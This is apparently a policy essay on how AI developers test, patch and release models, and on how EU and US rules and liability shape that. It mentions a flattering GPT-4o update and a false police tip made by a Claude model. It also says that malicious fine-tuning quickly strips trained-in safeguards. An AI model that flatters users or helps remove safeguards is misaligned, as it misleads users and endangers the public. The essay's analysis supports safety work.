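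Some recent open-weight models are competitive with hosted ones at programming. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, along with a comparison of Ergo and its rivals. On one coding test, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks and Ergo 74.2%, ahead of the hosted Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3%. Mistral Large 4, another open-weight model, solved 59.1%. But on a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9% and none of the three open-weight models reached 36%. These scores help a developer judge how much testing a model needs, but they don't show how much testing Amazon, Moonshot AI or Mistral did, or what any of the three models could do after malicious fine-tuning.

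How much of the harm a developer pays for may explain the uneven testing better than whether it can patch. In the worked example, a company that can't patch tests for 78 days if it pays for all the harm its product causes, 32 days if it pays for a tenth, and not at all if it pays for a fiftieth. An open-weight developer probably pays for a smaller share than a host does. The harm happens on other people's computers, often after several companies have modified the model, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it hard to establish who is responsible.

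Some developers also think that safety is partly the customer's job. After a critical report on AI companies in July 2026, Mistral replied that open weights let businesses "build in the specific safety controls their context requires", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral added that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also risky. This is a fair argument for giving a bank or a hospital control over the model it uses, since it may know its own risks better than Mistral does, but it doesn't address the risk from a criminal who downloads the same model and wants no controls.

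Customers may want a model that nobody can take back, even though that also makes any mistake in it permanent. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. That worry is understandable after Anthropic suspended two of its models for everyone in June.

Open weights do make outside testing easier. Researchers can examine the model itself without asking its developer for access, and can try attacks that a host might block. More people may therefore test a popular open-weight model than a hosted one. But they usually start after publication, when the developer can use their findings only to improve the next model.

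### The model that skipped its test

A developer can mistakenly publish a model's weights before completing its safety tests. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released a model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours. In a statement reproduced by Android Authority (2024), they apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces insults, threats and similar material. They said they hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new procedure.

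Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, according to a report in The Information that Slashdot quoted, but the researchers could still upload the files without that approval. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had copied the files before Microsoft removed them, and had put the copies back on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models.

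Microsoft seems to have been lucky. OctoAI, which offered a copy of the model to its own customers, ran toxicity tests with a testing firm called Vijil. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the Mistral model that Microsoft's researchers had started from. The copies were therefore probably less toxic than a model that anyone could already download. However, OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and only 50 of the 9,900 test prompts were deliberate attacks, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would have done in a review by Microsoft's board.

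If Microsoft had been hosting the model, it could have taken it offline for an afternoon to run the test. Because it had published the weights, discovering the missed test even a few hours after release was too late. The researchers' mistake shows that knowing a release is irreversible isn't enough to make people follow the procedure, though it doesn't mean that Microsoft took testing lightly. A lock on the company's publishing accounts that only the safety board could open would have been more reliable.

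### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Open-weight developers can't add protections after release, but they can try to build them into the weights beforehand. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker who strips out the model's refusals then still gets poor answers, and has to teach the model the missing subject.

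In experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering harmful documents out of the training data was more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. The model's other abilities suffered little, according to the institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on those experiments, report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

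OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o and also cut several sets of biology data by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had been trained on the full sets, and found no substantial difference in biology. Perhaps a model can learn most of a subject from half of the usual texts. If so, a developer has to remove nearly all the relevant material to make much difference.

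Filtering has other limits. It works better for a whole field of science than for a general tendency such as toxicity, because a model can learn a tendency from almost any text. It may not suit cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied later. One filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a text containing the answers. An attacker with the right papers could therefore get round the filter without training the model, though finding those papers may require expertise.

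A developer may not discover that its filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run, and may then have to start again. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore needs to test the filter on small models first, perhaps months before it has a finished model to test.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also train a finished model so that later fine-tuning doesn't restore the dangerous behaviour. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights until the attack stops working. This would be the closest replacement for patching refusals, but according to the UK AI Security Institute, attackers can undo current methods within minutes, using only dozens of training examples.

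According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of malicious examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps of training. This gap is a good reason to have someone other than the inventor test a defence, especially one that nobody can repair later. Defences that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

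Results have been hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measure success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models, including some with defences. It tries many settings for each attack, because an attack that fails with one setting may work with another.

A defence that survives thousands of fine-tuning steps might still not stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on that scale may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right training examples could be harder, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. For now, a developer should assume that a skilled attacker can remove any safeguard trained into the weights, and should decide on that basis whether to publish them.

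### Hosting the model first

The remaining option is to host a model for a while before publishing its weights. During that time the developer can watch how people use the model, patch problems and, if necessary, cancel the release of the weights. None of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' table reported doing this for safety.

Mistral opened Mistral Large 4 to the public through an API on October 6, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on October 29, after three more weeks of training that raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Mistral says it used feedback from the preview to improve the model. The case shows that a developer can gather feedback and retrain a very large model within 23 days, but it doesn't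 show that the preview made the model safer, because the reported improvements concern usefulness.

A preview of that length should catch conspicuous faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's users exposed in about three days. It would probably miss faults that take longer to surface, such as the false police tip that Anthropic discovered after 72 days. If the developer announces the publication date in advance, an attacker who finds a jailbreak during the preview also has a reason to keep it secret until the weights are out, when the developer can no longer block it.

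The developer also can't learn from the preview what people will do once they can alter the model, unless it lets them try. Casper and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which the developer offers fine-tuning on its own servers. They point out that a developer preparing for publication this way wouldn't normally want to block harmful training data, because it would learn more from seeing what people try to do. It would then have to monitor the resulting models closely, since some would be dangerous and already in use.

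More technical compromises are further from practical use. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let users download the rest, but each answer would require constant communication between the two parts, and users might be able to reconstruct the missing one. The developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form and keep control of the inputs, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion, at least 10,000 times as many.

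If a developer finds a serious flaw after publishing the weights, it can still take down the official download and offer a better model. The UK AI Security Institute thinks this can slow the spread of a harmful model and help make it obsolete. This approach should work fairly well for businesses, which generally want the newest version, but someone who values the old model because of its flaw has no reason to switch.

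## Rules that set a minimum before release

Mistral chose how long to host Large 4 before publishing its weights, and OpenAI chose how long to test gpt-oss. Legislators who don't want to leave such choices to developers can weaken the incentive to release first and patch later. They can require certain steps before release, regardless of what the provider could fix afterwards, or make the provider pay for harm done before the fix.

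Requiring a minimum period of testing has different effects from making the company pay for the harm its flaws cause. In the earlier worked example with 20 flaws, a rule requiring 30 days of testing would cut the flaws at launch to about 4.5. But if the company paid for none of the harm, it would have no financial reason to patch the remaining flaws, and if they lasted 500 days, they would cause $223 million of harm. With no testing rule, if the company paid for all the harm and patched within 20 days, the harm would be only $20 million.

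Liability therefore gives companies a reason to fix models quickly as well as to test them. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster cost ten times what the company was worth, the company would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so it would have less reason to take precautions than if it had to pay for all of it. That is a strong reason to require some testing for the worst dangers before release.

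### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission, which enforces these rules, gained the power to fine developers a year later. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, which the act presumes to pose "systemic risk". These developers must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

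The act leaves open how much testing is enough. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers who sign it to examine at least four dangers before launch: cyberattacks, loss of human control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable has to add safeguards and assess the model again. It may launch only when it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin in case attackers later get around its safeguards.

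Under the code, 20 business days counts as a sign that testers had enough time for most evaluations. Some of o3's testers had less than a week, and SecureBio had about 16 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's minimum far stricter than current industry practice.

However, each developer writes its own definition of an acceptable risk. The developer has to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains, but it doesn't need the office's approval. The Commission can later demand that a developer restrict or recall a model, which would work much better for a hosted model than for one that people have downloaded. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with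 the act.

For a model that changes every few weeks, how often a pre-release rule applies depends largely on what counts as a new release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does after the main training run, including after launch, as part of the same model's life. In an earlier draft, a provider's own modifications could have created a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). An update therefore doesn't restart the pre-release process, but the provider's duties continue after launch.

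The code requires the provider to repeat the full assessment before releasing a change that seriously undermines its earlier case for safety. Further training or new tools might do that if they made the model much more capable. A routine filter patch normally wouldn't, so the provider could release it immediately.

The provider initially judges whether a change is that serious. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so it would probably have decided against a new assessment. Even a full assessment might have missed the problem, because flattery doesn't fit any of the four dangers well.

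### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires disclosure more than testing. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one (Mayer Brown, 2025). Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. Goodwin (2025) describes these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

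Under SB 53, a company can publish its report on launch day. It doesn't have to wait or reach a required score, and if it promises only modest tests in its framework, those tests will satisfy the law. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 also omits the annual outside audits that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required.

Disclosure rules could still prevent a repeat of some of what happened in 2025. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, publishing its model card three weeks after release would probably break the law today. OpenAI also couldn't exempt a new model like GPT-4.1 just by saying it wasn't a frontier model, because the legal definition depends on computing power.

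Updates are harder to classify. *California SB 53* (2025) leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with its published criteria, but a company that wants to publish few reports can choose criteria that few updates would meet.

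New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops that ban and follows California's approach more closely. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk. A new office in New York's financial regulator can also write rules, and it might use that power to define what counts as a substantial modification.

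Both states set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, generally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These deadlines should shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, but they can't make a company discover an incident sooner. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of Claude's break-ins. Even if a 72-hour rule had covered that case, most of the delay would have come before the 72 hours began.

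### Voluntary promises in Washington

The US government has relied mostly on agreements with companies. A June 2026 executive order invited developers to give security agencies access to their most capable cybersecurity models for up to 30 days before release. A draft had proposed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after industry objected, according to PPC Land. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

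On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

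Each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date and still launch a model before an auditor has examined it.

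In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The laws would also let the government block a model's public release, or a company's own use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In an earlier essay, he compared AI models to aircraft and said that unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed".

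Amodei also proposes requiring a company with a much more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. This would not delay public release. The aim is to prevent AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them.

The length of the wait matters because companies can take a long time to notice faults. Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days. A company looking for a fault that hard to notice would find it during a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would reveal mainly the obvious faults.

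In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. Lifland also supports letting the government block releases, but warns that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed decisions. A legal minimum is easiest to enforce when it requires something an inspector can check, such as a completed test, though deciding whether the result is safe enough still takes judgement.

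### Paying for harm before the fix

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, and it covers products put on the market or into service after that date. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

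Ordinarily, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product, for example because the owner damaged it later. The directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control.

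Suppose an AI agent reads a malicious web page and deletes someone's family photographs. The attack uses a method that researchers discovered six months after the agent's release, and the provider has known about the method for weeks. The provider can't defend itself just by saying that the agent was safe on launch day, because it could have updated the agent since. If the agent was defective, the attacker's part in the deletion also doesn't reduce what the provider owes the victim.

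Server-side control extends a provider's responsibility for a model beyond its release. When a court decides how safe a product should have been, it can consider when the product left the manufacturer's control, and a hosted model stays under its provider's control for as long as it runs. A manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available, but that defence must also cover the period in which the manufacturer kept control. The defence becomes weaker once someone publishes a jailbreak.

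The directive should make early release less attractive financially without discouraging patching. A provider that fixes a flaw after six days still has to compensate people injured in that time, but it will have fewer victims than one that takes 60 days. The directive also reduces the legal risk of patching, since releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective.

A developer that publishes its model's weights may be responsible for a shorter time, because the directive doesn't hold a manufacturer responsible when an owner fails to install an available update. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A court might decide that a large company's open-weight release is commercial, but the company would still have less control over the model than a host would. The directive could therefore put more pressure on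 a developer that hosts its model, and can repair it, than on one that publishes the weights.

The directive covers only some of the harm that AI models do. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Businesses can't claim, nor can people who have lost only money. Someone whose paranoia was worsened by a sycophantic model might have a case, though proving the model's role could be difficult. Someone who lost their savings on a business plan the model had praised would have no case.

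It is also unclear whether bad advice from a chatbot counts as a defect. Under the directive, information isn't a product. In a 2021 case under the previous rules, the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product after a reader suffered a skin reaction. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. An AI provider might argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is information too, but an injured user could reply that the software that produced it was defective.

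OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, about three weeks before the new directive's cutoff, so the older rules, which never mentioned software, presumably apply to it. But a substantially modified product can count as a new one, so a major update in 2027 might bring the model under the new directive, though a small one might not.

Liability rules in the US vary by state. Amodei argues that US safety legislation should add to liability, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but considers liability insufficient on its own. Amodei would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, a less strict standard than the EU's no-fault rule. A company that tested well and patched quickly would have a good defence in the US, but in the EU it could still have to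 pay if its product was defective.

### When a rule delays the repair

A fixed waiting period delays repairs as well as flaws. If every change had to wait 14 days, OpenAI would have had to hold the new GPT-4o instructions it used on the night of April 27, 2025 until May 11, and the model would have kept flattering people in the meantime. In the worked example, the wait would let ten flaws do another $14 million of harm after their patches were ready.

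Urgent repairs and rollbacks could be exempt from the waiting period, but they should still go through automated tests and, where possible, a staged rollout, because CrowdStrike released its faulty file through a similar expedited process.

Strict rules for each update can also discourage patching. Suppose a flaw does $10,000 of harm a day and the provider will replace the model in 40 days, so leaving the flaw alone would do $400,000 of harm. If the required assessment costs $500,000, even a provider that pays for all the harm saves money by not fixing the flaw. If the assessment costs $20,000, the provider would fix it. Providers might also hold several patches for one assessment, which would leave the first flaw they found open longest. Liability for missing updates encourages patching, but it can't make an expensive approval process worthwhile for small repairs.

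Rules that apply only to launches can miss small updates that matter just as much. California's phrase "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" may not cover an edit like xAI's to the code around Grok, which did not change the model's weights. The EU code does cover changes to a model's tools and the systems around it, which works better for hosted products.

Both laws concentrate on catastrophic dangers, so neither would have done much about Grok's antisemitic posts or GPT-4o's flattery. That focus is reasonable for a legal minimum, because no patch can undo a catastrophe. But it leaves a gap for faults that are hard to notice and serious for individuals, though not catastrophic. For those faults, the threat of having to pay compensation may be the only legal pressure on a provider, and victims have to find out what harmed them before they can claim it.

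### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with software that its makers keep improving. In the US, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

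The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. For example, a plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, as long as the software still finds 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set without raising more false alarms. If the manufacturer wanted the same software to look for tumours, it would have to apply again.

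The AI Act uses a related idea for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. No equivalent exists for general-purpose models, but a plan for a hosted one might look like this:

| Change | Condition for going live |
|---|---|
| Retraining a filter on a new jailbreak | It blocks variants of the jailbreak and all earlier attacks, and refuses few extra harmless requests |
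| Rolling back to an earlier version | The earlier version passed its own assessment, and the filters cover serious flaws found since |
| Rewriting the system prompt | Graders compare old and new answers to a fixed set of conversations, and a staged rollout follows |
| Loosening a filter | Testers attack it as thoroughly as they attacked the original |
| Retraining the model or giving it new tools | Outside the plan, so the provider repeats the full assessment if the change is significant |

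The limits would need care, because a strict one could block a useful patch. A plan that let a patch raise the share of harmless requests blocked by only one percentage point would have stopped Anthropic's retrained Opus 4 filter, which cut successful attacks by about 95%. A better plan might let such a patch run for two weeks while the company refined it to block fewer harmless requests.

Small declines can add up over many patches, so the provider should compare each version with both the previous one and the one the regulator originally approved.

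This approach suits filters better than general behaviour. Stroke-detection software performs one task, and doctors can check whether its results are correct. A chatbot has thousands of uses, so a plan could leave out an important test. OpenAI could have met every condition in a plan for GPT-4o and still released the sycophantic update if the plan had no test for sycophancy.

No US agency can currently approve such a plan for a general-purpose model, but companies could include one in the safety frameworks that California already requires. The plan would clarify what counts as "substantially modified", and the outside auditors that companies have promised to hire by December 31 could check whether the companies' changes stayed within it.
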